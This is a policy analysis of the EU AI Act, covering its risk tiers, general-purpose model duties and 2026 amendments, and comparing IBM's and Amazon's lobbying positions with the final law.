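# IBM's and Amazon's positions on the EU AI Act

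## What the AI Act requires and whom it binds

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force in August 2024 and sets duties for companies that make, sell or use AI in the EU, including companies headquartered elsewhere. IBM, the US software and consulting company, and Amazon, the US retailer that also owns the cloud business Amazon Web Services (AWS), each have several roles in the supply chain that the law covers. Both argued publicly about what the law should require and whom it should bind.

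Most of the Act regulates AI systems by their use, so the same technology can be subject to heavy duties in a hiring tool and none in a spam filter. A separate chapter regulates general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their own products. The duties in that chapter apply to the model however it is later used.

### Four levels of risk

*AI Act*, an overview by the European Commission, which drafted the law, sets out four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or personal traits and treating them worse as a result. High-risk systems, such as software that sorts CVs for recruiters, are legal but carry most of the duties. The duties for limited-risk systems are mostly about openness. For example, a company that supplies a chatbot must design it so that people know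 they are dealing with a machine. All other systems, such as spam filters, count as minimal risk, and the Act imposes no duties specific to them.

A system can be high-risk in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and the marking of exams. Annex I covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as the software in a surgical robot. Article 6(3) exempts a system in an Annex III area if the company concludes that it does only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. The company must write that assessment down before it sells the system, and enter the system in an EU database. The company therefore makes the first judgement on whether the high-risk duties apply. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, so a tool that ranks job applicants will rarely qualify.

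The main duties for high-risk systems are in Articles 9 to 15 and fall on the provider, roughly the company that makes the system. Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life by identifying what could go wrong in proper use and foreseeable misuse, taking measures, and testing whether they work. Under Article 10, the data the provider uses for training and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and the provider must look for biases in it. Article 11 requires technical documentation that demonstrates compliance and gives the authorities enough information to check it. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that a person can oversee it in use, including by understanding its limits, disregarding its output and stopping it.

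Before selling a system, the provider must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets these requirements. For most Annex III uses, the provider does the assessment itself, and only biometric systems can require an outside body. The provider then signs a declaration, affixes the CE mark also found on toys and electrical goods, and registers the system.

In practice, how companies comply depends largely on harmonised standards, the European technical standards that turn phrases like "sufficiently representative" into requirements an engineer can test. A company that follows them is legally presumed to meet the duties they cover. Without them, a company has to guess what would satisfy a regulator. The standards came late, which changed the Act's timetable more than any argument of principle did.

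### General-purpose models and the 10^25 threshold

The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different downstream products. Under Article 53, its provider must keep documentation on training, testing and evaluation ready for the authorities, chiefly the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for AI. The provider must also give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. If a provider releases a model under a free and open-source licence and makes its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) public, only the copyright and summary requirements apply. This exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk.

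Systemic risk, in the Act's sense, comes from "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Nobody can read such a property off a model directly, so Article 51 uses the amount of computing as a stand-in. The Act presumes high-impact capabilities when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, each of them a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. A common rule of thumb estimates the total as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

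6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24

That model is just under the threshold, and one twice its size, trained on the same text, is well over it. A provider can challenge the presumption by arguing that its model poses no systemic risk despite the computing used to train it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, or change the threshold.

Article 55 also requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware against intrusion. Following a voluntary Code of Practice is one way for providers to show that they meet the general-purpose duties. These duties apply to an American developer as soon as it places its model on the EU market. According to the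 explanatory website artificialintelligenceact.eu, they also apply if the developer builds the model into its own product and sells that product in the EU.

### Who owes what: one hiring tool, four companies

The Act's two main roles are provider and deployer. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer, called the "user" in early drafts, uses an AI system in its professional work. Suppose one firm trains a language model, a cloud company hosts it, a software company builds a hiring tool on it, and an employer uses the tool to rank applicants. The employer is a deployer, and the firm that trained the model and the company that built the tool are providers if they supply them under their own names.

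The firm that trains the model is the provider of a general-purpose model. It must give the software house information about the model under Article 53, and it must also meet the duties in Article 55 if the model crosses the threshold. It does not have to carry out a conformity assessment of the hiring tool, because the tool is the software house's system.

The cloud company is the hardest to place. Article 3 lists six kinds of "operator": provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer and distributor. A host is not among them. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, sorts the chain into model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers, which leaves no obvious slot for a host either. What the cloud company owes depends on what exactly it sells:

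- If it offers a model under its own name, it is a provider.
- If it resells another firm's finished AI system, it is probably a distributor. Reselling a bare model does not fit that definition, which speaks only of systems.
- If it supplies tools or services that go into the hiring tool, Article 25(4) applies. The cloud company and the software house must then agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the software house will get.

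It is less clear whether plain computing capacity counts as such a service. The Act's preamble mentions work like model training, testing and integration, which suggests something more than renting out servers. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, argues more generally that real AI supply chains are often far more complex and dynamic than the Act's fixed roles.

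The software house has the heaviest duties. As the provider of a high-risk system, it is responsible for risk management, data quality, documentation, design for human oversight and the conformity assessment. But it did not train the model, and may know little about the data or the failures found in testing. It can meet its duties only if its suppliers share what they know, so the supplier rules matter a great deal to anyone who sells models or AI services to businesses.

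The employer is the deployer, and the European Commission's *Article 26* page lists its duties in full. The employer must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority for it, and monitor how the tool performs. If it controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant and representative. It must keep the automatic logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the tool presents a risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. It must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system on them. Before using a tool on existing staff, it must inform the workers and their representatives.

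Under Article 25(1), a deployer or distributor becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or uses a system that was not high-risk for a high-risk purpose. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025), which maps the Act's actors, treats this "role transformation" as a separate topic. An employer that uses a general office chatbot to rank applicants, for example, takes on the provider's duties. The original supplier must then help the new provider with documentation and access, unless it has clearly specified that customers are not to turn its system into a high-risk one. A company that sells general-purpose tools to thousands of businesses can therefore avoid this duty with a sentence in its terms of use.

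### From the 2021 proposal to the Digital Omnibus

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT, and its draft had no chapter on general-purpose models. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its version in December 2022 and added provisions on general-purpose AI. Parliament adopted its own version in June 2023, with separate duties for providers of what it called foundation models. Negotiators reached a political agreement in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. A company that commented on "the AI Act" in 2021 and again in 2023 may therefore have been discussing quite different texts.

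The duties were to start in stages. In 2026 the EU moved some of the dates through an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Duties | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged; one new ban from 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
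| Transparency, such as for chatbots | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged; until 2 December 2026 for the marking of AI-made content by systems already on sale |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) called for a delay because member states were late in naming their authorities and harmonised standards for high-risk systems were missing. The Commission wanted the high-risk duties to start once standards or other support tools were available, but Parliament and Council wrote fixed dates into the law instead. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) reports that 423 members voted in favour and 57 against in the final vote in June, with 174 abstentions. The amendment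 took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for hiring tools would have begun.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only gave itself more time. This is largely right for the core of the high-risk regime, since the requirements on risk management, documentation and oversight are almost unchanged. But the delay also exempts a high-risk system that is on the market before the new date until its design changes significantly, and only the first unit of that type and model needs to have gone on sale before then. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could stay outside the regime for years. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, in August 2030.

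The Omnibus also expressly lists AI models among the items whose suppliers must sign a written agreement with the maker of a high-risk system. Releasing a general-purpose model as free and open-source does not exempt its supplier. If a customer has become the provider, the supplier must give it sufficient documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow access for testing. The Omnibus lets authorities fine breaches of either duty up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

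Supervision also shifted towards Brussels. The AI Office alone now supervises most AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. It also has sole supervision of AI inside the very large online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include AI in regulated products and in critical infrastructure. The software house in the example would answer to a national authority, but the model firm would answer to the AI Office if it sold its own hiring tool.

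On other points Parliament and Council gave companies less relief than the Commission had proposed. The Commission wanted to drop companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI. Companies must still take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee any particular level of it. The Commission also wanted to abolish registration for systems that use the Article 6(3) exemption, but the final law only shortens the entry. The new ban covers AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.

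The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement for general-purpose models, banned practices, transparency and AI literacy. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. As of December 2026, a regulator can already fine firms that train general-purpose models, while software companies and employers have another year before the high-risk duties apply to them.

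## IBM's case for regulating uses of AI

IBM set out its position 15 months before the Commission proposed the Act. Hagemann and Leclerc (2020), in *IBM calls for precision regulation on AI*, asked for rules that target specific risky uses of AI and leave the technology itself alone. The two directed the IBM Policy Lab, the company's policy unit, from Washington and Brussels. They made five demands on companies, which IBM later re-issued in slightly different words:

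- Appoint a senior official who answers for trustworthy AI inside the company.
- Assess each system's potential for harm. A quick appraisal will do for low-risk uses, but high-risk uses need a detailed assessment that the company documents, keeps and opens to audit.
- Tell consumers and businesses what an AI system is for. This does not extend to source code or trade secrets.
- Be able to explain how a system reached a conclusion that could significantly affect someone, and keep audit trails of the input and training data.
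- Test for bias, robustness and security before sale or use, and again later where appropriate.

Under these demands, a company's duties depend on its role. In IBM's scheme, a "provider" contributes research, tools or programming interfaces, while an "owner" trains, controls or operates the model that is put to commercial use. Both must appoint the official, assess risks and test for bias. Owners must also ensure that their use of the system complies with anti-discrimination, privacy and other laws, and for many uses they must keep retesting after launch. Owners and operators also give consumers key documentation, such as error analysis.

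These labels do not match the Act's. A bank that trains a credit-scoring model is an owner in IBM's scheme but a provider under the Act. The company that sold the bank its software is a provider in IBM's scheme but usually isn't one under the Act. Anyone who reads the 2020 proposal using the Act's definitions will therefore misread who bears the extra duties, which the proposal places on the customers of companies like IBM.

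The proposal was also less strict than the Act that followed. IBM thought that bias testing could rely on agreed definitions, best practices and global standards, without new AI-specific requirements. It also suggested some protection from liability for companies that certify to such standards. The Act's presumption of conformity helps a company show a regulator that it complies, but does not shield it from lawsuits.

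### The 2021 submission and the final law

IBM told the Commission in 2021 that the draft Act rested on "the right set of principles". It supported the bans in Article 5 and noted that it had stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition. It also supported the duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. IBM used much of the rest of its submission to ask for changes.

| IBM's request in 2021 | The law after the 2026 amendments | Result |
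|---|---|---|
| Limit the definition of an AI system to software that really uses AI | Article 3 follows the definition of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, which turns on whether a system infers how to produce its outputs | Largely met |
| Exclude "building block" tools, and state that suppliers of tools and pre-trained models are not providers | Article 25 puts the high-risk duties on whoever gives a system its high-risk purpose, but makers of general-purpose models have duties of their own | Met for most tools, refused for models |
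| Stop treating all employment software as high-risk | Annex III still lists recruitment and staff management; Article 6(3) exempts narrow tasks | Partly met |
| Replace error-free data with data vetted to industry standards | Article 10 asks for data as free of errors as possible | Partly met |
| Drop the demand that users "fully understand" a system | Article 14 asks that overseers "properly understand" its relevant capacities and limits | Largely met |
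| Let the Commission write its own technical specifications only where standards prove inadequate | Article 41 makes it request standards first, but it may also step in if they are refused or late | Largely met |
| Give companies a single point of contact among the authorities | Article 70 makes each member state name one, but there is none for the whole EU | Partly met |
| Delete regulators' access to source code | Article 74 keeps it as a last resort | Refused, with limits |
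| Allow more than 24 months before the duties start | Article 113 now gives about 40 months for Annex III uses and 48 for AI in regulated products | Refused for Annex III in 2024, met in 2026 |

IBM wrote that the request about tools was "of particular concern" because customers use many of its products to build and train their own AI systems. IBM got most of what it wanted for these products. A tool supplier does not take on the duties of the company that builds the high-risk system, but it must cooperate with that company, a requirement IBM had already accepted in 2021.

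IBM lost the argument over pre-trained models. According to Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, the Czech presidency of the Council proposed that high-risk general-purpose AI should meet all the high-risk duties. Parliament wanted duties for foundation models whatever their risk category, and IBM's clause would have exempted the companies that Parliament wanted to cover. According to a 2023 negotiating note from the Council of the EU, the Council and Parliament both aimed to distribute responsibilities more fairly along the supply chain.

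IBM overstated its complaint about employment software. The draft covered only certain HR functions, such as screening applicants, deciding on promotions and monitoring performance, and the final Act keeps a similar list. But the exemption in Article 6(3) partly meets IBM's request. For example, a program that only puts CVs into a uniform format can be exempt from the high-risk duties.

IBM was right that no company could promise error-free data. It proposed instead that data be "appropriately vetted for errors and completeness in accordance with industry standards", which would have regulated how companies checked their data rather than the quality of the data. A company that ran the usual checks and still missed a serious fault might have complied. The final wording no longer requires error-free data, but it still sets a standard for the data themselves.

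IBM worried that the source-code provision could expose its trade secrets, and it saw no need for regulators to read code at all. Article 74 lets an authority see source code only if it gives reasons, needs the code to judge compliance, and has already exhausted tests and documentation or found them insufficient. IBM seems to have accepted this. *Deutschlands Wettbewerbsfähigkeit bei KI sichern*, a paper IBM sent to members of the German parliament in March 2025, asked only that trade secrets stay protected when authorities see source code.

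IBM wanted a transition period of more than 24 months so that outside assessors could hire and train staff and harmonised standards could be ready. Legislators gave 36 months for AI in regulated products but kept 24 for Annex III uses such as recruitment. The standards then ran late, as IBM had foreseen five years earlier, and the EU postponed the duties.

Trade associations and governments asked for some of the same things as IBM, so a match between an IBM request and the final text does not show that IBM caused the match.

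### Who is the provider when a bank uses Watson Studio?

IBM's example of a building-block tool was Watson Studio, a workspace where data scientists build AI models. A bank might use it to train a credit-scoring system, which is high-risk, on the bank's own loan records.

Under the 2021 draft, the bank is the provider because it develops the system and puts it into service under its own name. IBM read the draft the same way, but worried that the definition of an AI system was broad enough to cover Watson Studio as well.

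Under IBM's amendment the bank is still the provider, and a new clause says that IBM is not one.

The final Act also makes the bank both the provider and, because it uses the system itself, the deployer. The bank therefore has the main duties for high-risk systems. As a supplier, IBM must give the bank only the help set out in their written agreement.

So the amendment would have changed very little for this bank, but it would have mattered if the bank had started from a general-purpose language model trained by IBM. IBM's clause covered suppliers of "pre-trained models", so IBM would still have had no duties as a provider. Under the final Act, IBM has duties as the provider of that model, whatever the bank builds with it. If IBM sold the bank a finished credit-scoring system under its own name, it would be the provider of a high-risk system.

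### The argument for regulating uses

IBM's case can be set out in four premises:

1. The same AI can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another.
2. Nobody can therefore judge the risk without knowing the use, who relies on the system and how far a person checks its output.
3. The organisation that chooses the use is best placed to prevent the harm.
4. Rules on the technology itself also burden harmless uses, and they weigh most on small companies and open-source developers.

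If all four hold, the law should attach duties to risky uses and place them mainly on whoever puts the AI to that use.

The first premise, that risk lies in how AI is applied, is easy to accept. In its *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group*, the AI Alliance, an industry and research group that IBM co-founded, compares summarising a restaurant menu with summarising a patient's symptoms. The German, French and Italian governments also said that the inherent risks lie in the application of AI, in a 2023 position reproduced in Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*. *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) goes further and argues that the Act's separate category for general-purpose models is inconsistent with a truly risk-based approach.

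The fourth premise also has support. *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, from the Brussels economic think tank Bruegel, called Parliament's plan for duties for model developers a positive step. But it warned that imposing all of them on every developer would strengthen firms already in the lead, such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

The third premise is the weak one. *AI Act Trilogue Recommendations* (2023), from the business association Polish Confederation Lewiatan, defends it by arguing that the deployer often decides what a system is for and is therefore better placed to comply. The deployer is better placed to carry out some duties, such as training staff or letting a rejected applicant appeal, but choosing a use does not give it control over the model.

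Suppose the bank rents access to another firm's language model and sees only its answers. The model's training text has left it biased against people from certain districts. The bank might notice odd results, but it cannot inspect that text or retrain the original model. It can do even less about poor security at the developer, or about a dangerous ability that the developer failed to remove. A thousand customers would each have to look for the same defect, and only the developer could repair it for all of them. In a statement on the December 2023 deal, Hacker (2023) concluded that the agreed minimum of transparency and copyright duties fell short, and that rules on cybersecurity, content moderation and safety were crucial for all foundation models.

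IBM accepts that developers have responsibilities, and its 2020 proposal gave every organisation in the development chain a share in testing for fairness and security. During the 2023 debate, IBM conceded in *What policymakers need to know about foundation models* that these models can pose new risks, including false but plausible output. It still wanted rules "appropriately focused on the deployers of AI systems". It asked policymakers for transparency, flexible approaches, different treatment for different business models, and careful study of emerging risks. Under this approach, deployers would be responsible for how they use a model, with developers disclosing what they know about it.

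IBM argues that a defect in an AI system does harm only through some use of the system. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework* (2025) describes how to match models to a particular use by identifying the risks relevant to that use and then testing candidate models for them. The AI Alliance adds that a law that ignores the other companies in the chain could force developers to micromanage what their customers do.

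IBM's other reply is that openness lets anyone, not only the developer, examine a model and find its faults. The 2025 paper for the German parliament says that "many eyes" have given open-source software strong security. The World Economic Forum article *Why protecting an open AI ecosystem should be a cornerstone of technology* (2024) makes the same case, with the open-source Linux Foundation as its model.

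I do not find either reply sufficient.

A developer can test and secure a model before release without monitoring every customer, so the warning about micromanagement does not apply to most of what Hacker asked for. Openness helps only with open models, and only partly. Outsiders can test an open model and retrain their own copy, but the published parameters do not reveal the training data, and fixing one copy does not fix the others. The Act keeps use-based rules for AI systems and adds a limited set of duties for model developers, an approach that fits the evidence better than IBM's position does.

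### What IBM stands to gain

The argument suits IBM's business because a law that puts the main duties on customers eases the burden on IBM, which sells them AI tools. It also gives those customers a reason to buy compliance software, such as IBM's watsonx.governance. In the presentation *EU AI Act*, Friedrich (2025), an IBM executive who works on technical standards, matches the product's functions to the Act article by article, from risk management to record-keeping and human oversight.

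IBM's request to treat business models differently is consistent with its case for regulating uses of AI. In *Open, Collaborative, Competitive* (2024), its policy agenda for the EU, IBM, which sells mainly to businesses, argued that firms selling to other businesses raise different problems from consumer services because they work under contracts and lack unrestricted access to client data.

IBM's models are also fairly small. The largest in Granite, its family of open models, has 34 billion parameters, according to Friedrich. By the usual rule of thumb, a model of that size would reach the 10^25 threshold only after training on about 49 trillion tokens of text. The extra duties for systemic-risk models were therefore more likely to fall on IBM's larger rivals.

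In *Byte by byte* (2023), Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, accuses Big Tech in general of trying to evade compliance by assigning it to "downstream deployers". IBM's 2021 clause on pre-trained models fits that description. IBM's record on tools is easier to defend, because the bank in the example knows more than IBM about its loan data and customers.

### From the AI Alliance to the German lobby register

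In December 2023, days before negotiators agreed on the Act, IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance to promote open AI development. Fortune (2023) lists Dell, Sony, the chipmakers AMD and Intel, and several universities and start-ups among its members. Futurum Group's *The Push for Open Systems* quotes a passage from around the launch in which the IBM Policy Lab urged policymakers to regulate applications whether the model behind them is open or closed. The Lab also opposed any licensing regime for AI, which it said would limit competition and even harm safety. The final Act has no general licensing system for models and lightens the duties for open ones.

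IBM (2024) welcomed the Act on 13 March 2024, the day Parliament approved it. In the statement, Christina Montgomery, its chief privacy and trust officer, praised "comprehensive, smart AI legislation" and offered watsonx.governance to help clients comply. In IBM's *AI will change the world*, Ana Paula Assis, who runs its business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, called the Act a breakthrough. Neither text mentions the chapter on general-purpose models, the part furthest from what IBM had asked for.

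From then on, IBM mostly talked about implementation. In its September 2024 agenda, it asked the EU to make the Act work instead of adding more regulation. It wanted authorities to help companies comply, and wanted companies such as IBM to be closely involved in drawing up codes and guidelines.

IBM took the same position in Germany, where companies must register their lobbying of the federal parliament and government. The Bundestag Lobbyregister's *Praxistaugliche nationale Implementierung des EU AI Acts* (2026) records an IBM project on the "practicable national implementation" of the Act, active from 26 June 2024 to 24 June 2026. In the entry, IBM welcomed the risk-based approach and what it called a fair division of liability between developers and those who put AI on the market. It asked for European standards largely identical to those of ISO, the international standards body, and for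 work on the codes of practice to start early.

In the March 2025 paper attached to the entry, IBM praised the Act for recognising the different roles in the supply chain, for its OECD-based definition of AI and for its treatment of open source. It backed the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, as Germany's AI supervisor. It also asked for well-funded authorities and warned against the kind of regional fragmentation it saw in data protection enforcement.

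IBM did not register a direct successor to this project. Bundestag Lobbyregister's *IBM Deutschland GmbH* (2026), the company's entry as of 2 July 2026, lists seven projects, none of which mentions the AI Act. The closest concerns the European Commission's digital programme, where IBM asks for open source as the first choice, evidence-based impact assessments for new laws and a transatlantic agenda on AI governance. The newest paper, sent the same day, covers the Hightech Agenda, the German government's technology and innovation programme. The AI Act project ended on the date of IBM's annual update to the register, so its removal may have been routine.

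IBM said little in its own name about postponing the high-risk duties. Friedrich discussed the idea in September 2025, two months before the Commission proposed a delay. He noted that new dates would need a new legislative proposal and the agreement of Parliament and Council. He also warned that standards might not be ready in time and that many drafts were too complex for industry to implement. But he did not call for a delay, and he expected market surveillance authorities to give companies some direction if the standards were late.

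IBM appears to have made no public statement of its own on the 2026 postponement. Bitkom, a German trade association to which IBM belongs, did comment on the Commission's proposal. Its *Digital Omnibus 2025* welcomed the wider package as a step in the right direction but complained that it was not ambitious enough, a view IBM may not share.

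## What Amazon and AWS have asked for

Amazon has said much less in public than IBM about what the Act should contain. Its requests mostly concern who enforces the law and whether authorities apply it the same way everywhere. The Act affects Amazon because the company trains AI models, hosts other firms' models and manages a very large workforce.

### Amazon as model provider, host and employer

Amazon trains the Nova family of general-purpose models and offers them through Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that gives customers access to AI models. If a software company builds a hiring tool on Nova, Amazon is the model's provider and has the Article 53 duties on documentation, copyright and training content. For models on the market before August 2025, such as Nova Premier, Amazon has until August 2027 to comply.

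Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes how the company tests Nova models for three dangers before release: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations, and the automation of AI research. Amazon also used outside evaluators for Nova Premier. These tests resemble what Article 55 requires for systemic-risk models. The report is much vaguer about training data. It lists licensed, proprietary, open-source and publicly available data, which would probably not be enough for the summary that Article 53 requires.

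In McKinsey's *A time to be bold*, Tanuja Randery, who runs AWS in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, says Bedrock also offers models from Anthropic, Mistral AI and OpenAI. If the software house chooses a Mistral model, Mistral has the duties of a model provider. AWS is only the host, a role the Act does not define. But if AWS also supplies tools that become part of the hiring product, such as its Guardrails filters, AWS and the software house must agree in writing on what information and help AWS will provide.

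AWS could not easily check what the tool is for. Amazon says Bedrock does not store or review customers' prompts or the models' answers, or share them with the firms whose models it offers. This protects customers' data, but it also means neither AWS nor Mistral would normally see from the prompts and answers that a general-purpose model was ranking job applicants.

Customers who fine-tune a model, meaning that they train it further for their own purposes, can themselves become model providers if they do enough of it. AWS's *Navigating EU AI Act requirements for LLM fine-tuning on Amazon SageMaker AI* advises them to track the computing they use. Commission guidelines from 2025 suggest a threshold of one third of the computing used to train the original model. Few customers will come close to this threshold, which for a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens is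 3 × 10^24 operations, or about five trillion further tokens.

Amazon is the deployer of any high-risk system it uses to recruit, promote or monitor workers, and also the provider if it builds the system itself. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had built and then abandoned an experimental tool for rating job applicants. Amazon had trained the tool on past CVs, most of them from men, and it marked down CVs that contained the word "women's". Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

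If Amazon built such a tool for use today, most of the Act's high-risk duties would apply from December 2027:

- As provider, Amazon would have to examine the CVs for bias, correct what it found and assess the tool's conformity before using it.
- As deployer, it would have to assign trained people to oversee the tool and tell applicants about it.

A tool that Amazon put into service before that date would escape these duties until its design changed significantly.

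The 2018 case shows why hiring is on the high-risk list. The bias came from ordinary company records, and a rejected applicant could not have noticed it. The Act requires the provider to look for such faults. Amazon found this one and dropped the tool without an AI law, which could count against regulation, but an employer with fewer engineers might never have looked.

### One supervisor instead of several

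There is little public record of Amazon's own views on the draft high-risk and general-purpose rules, so its requests cannot be compared with the final law clause by clause, as IBM's can. Its clearest request about the Act is in the German lobby register and dates from June 2024, after legislators had adopted the law.

AWS and Amazon Deutschland registered almost the same project in the Lobbyregister within a day of each other. In its entry, *Umsetzungsgesetze zum europäischen AI Act* (2024), AWS asks for national implementation to be as uniform as possible and for a central supervisory structure, with a single contact point and no division of responsibilities among several authorities. In its entry of the same name, Amazon Deutschland gives the reason as reducing bureaucracy for companies. Both companies also want the central body to enforce AI-specific requirements that are not in the Act.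 Both entries were still in the register in late June 2026.

The Act has the same text in all 27 member states, but national authorities enforce much of it. A company that sells AI for hiring, lending, medical devices and machinery in every member state would deal with 108 authorities if each country had a separate supervisor for each field, or 27 if each country had only one. Authorities may disagree about what counts as "sufficiently representative" data, in which case the company must either make different versions of a product or build everything to the strictest reading.

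In *Building a Strong and Competitive EU*, a 2025 brochure of policy requests, Amazon complains that national authorities often give differing guidance on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. It asks the EU to harmonise how countries interpret EU rules and to move away from "fragmented and duplicative enforcement".

Specialist regulators would lose power under the German proposal. A financial supervisor that already inspects a bank's lending knows which errors in a credit score matter. It would no longer apply the AI rules to that bank's scoring system, and would have to pass its findings to an authority that knows less about lending. A medical regulator would be in the same position with diagnostic software. A central authority could pool scarce AI engineers and give more consistent answers, but it would still need the specialists' knowledge.

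A single contact point affects the specialists very little, because it mainly changes where companies send their questions, and Article 70 already requires one in each country. Ending the division of supervision is a much bigger request. Article 74 makes financial supervisors the default authority for high-risk AI that banks use in their financial services, and product-safety authorities the default for AI in regulated products. Countries can depart from these defaults if they ensure coordination, but for police and migration uses they must choose a data protection authority or a similarly independent body. Germany could therefore grant only part of what Amazon wants.

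AWS makes similar requests about other laws. Lobbyregister's *Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL* (2025) shows the company asking for harmonised cybersecurity rules, German reporting duties for data centres that match the EU's, and uniform application of a German law on health data in the cloud. These requests are unsurprising from a company that sells much the same service in every country.

The Digital Omnibus on AI has since centralised some supervision at EU level. Simmons & Simmons' *Provisional agreement reached on AI Omnibus package to amend EU AI Act* describes the May 2026 deal as centralising enforcement for general-purpose AI systems in the AI Office. That would cover any hiring tool Amazon itself builds on Nova. The office also supervises the AI inside Amazon's online shop, which the EU classes as a very large platform. Amazon's German entries concern national law, so they are not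 evidence that its lobbying produced this change.

### AWS's statement of June 2025

AWS gave its fullest account of the Act in *Building trust in AI*, a June 2025 statement by Sara Duffer. In it, AWS supports the Act's "goal of promoting trustworthy AI products and services". This is narrower than supporting the Act itself, and AWS does not say which rules it thinks are right.

The statement is more definite about responsibility. AWS provides "the building blocks for compliant solutions", while customers remain responsible for working out how the Act applies to their use of its services and for complying with it. IBM had asked for this kind of division in 2021, also for what it called building-block tools. The final Act largely contains this division, so AWS could present it as a description of the law. The description is fair for a bank that trains a credit-scoring system on AWS, but it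 leaves out Amazon's own duties as the provider of Nova. The statement mentions that the Act has separate duties for model providers without saying that Amazon is one. Randery said in the McKinsey interview that the technology itself rarely causes the problems, which come from "the governance and the use case". This view is also close to IBM's case for regulating uses.

AWS cites several voluntary steps as evidence of its commitment. Amazon was an early signatory of the AI Pact, a set of pledges that the Commission invited companies to make before the Act's duties applied. AWS also publishes "service cards" on the uses and limits of its AI services. Four of these services, including Bedrock, are certified to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. This certification does not give the presumption of conformity that comes with the Act's harmonised standards.

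AWS also wrongly tells customers in the statement that every AI system has to satisfy some of the Act's requirements, on matters such as fairness and transparency. The Act has no specific requirements for minimal-risk systems such as spam filters, which are the large majority of AI systems, so a customer who relied on this claim would overestimate what the law demands.

### What the 68% figure can show

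AWS opens the statement with a survey finding that 68% of European businesses struggle to understand their responsibilities under the Act. The consultancy Strand Partners ran the survey for AWS. *‘Two-tier’ AI economy is emerging between startups and corporations* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the survey covered 1,000 members of the public and 1,000 business leaders across the EU, the UK and Switzerland.

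Those numbers are probably per country. Strand Partners' *Detailed Methodology*, written for the previous edition, describes a survey of about 1,000 business leaders in each of 14 countries, or 14,111 in all. The firm recruited founders, chief executives and other top managers through online panels and weighted the sample to match the business population. The business news site CBN also reports 1,000 businesses for Greece alone in a later study in the series.

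The sample is large enough, since even 1,000 randomly chosen respondents would put the true figure within about three percentage points of 68%. A bigger weakness is that neither AWS's statement nor Amazon's *AI adoption outpaces early mobile phone uptake*, which announced the results, gives the wording of the question. People are more likely to agree with a statement like "I struggle to understand my responsibilities" than to raise the problem unprompted.

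The survey's online panel of executives may also lean towards companies that already use AI. The survey found that 42% of businesses consistently used AI in 2024, while Ipsos' *Making AI work for Europe*, a report commissioned by Google, cites Eurostat data that put the share of EU businesses using AI at about 20% in 2025. Different definitions may explain some of the gap.

The survey is reasonable evidence that many managers found the Act confusing in early 2025, before most of its duties applied and while guidance was still scarce. Randery's description was milder than the headline figure: she told Nolan that businesses were "struggling a little bit" to keep up. Clearer guidance could remove the confusion without changing any duties, so the figure does not show that the duties are too strict.

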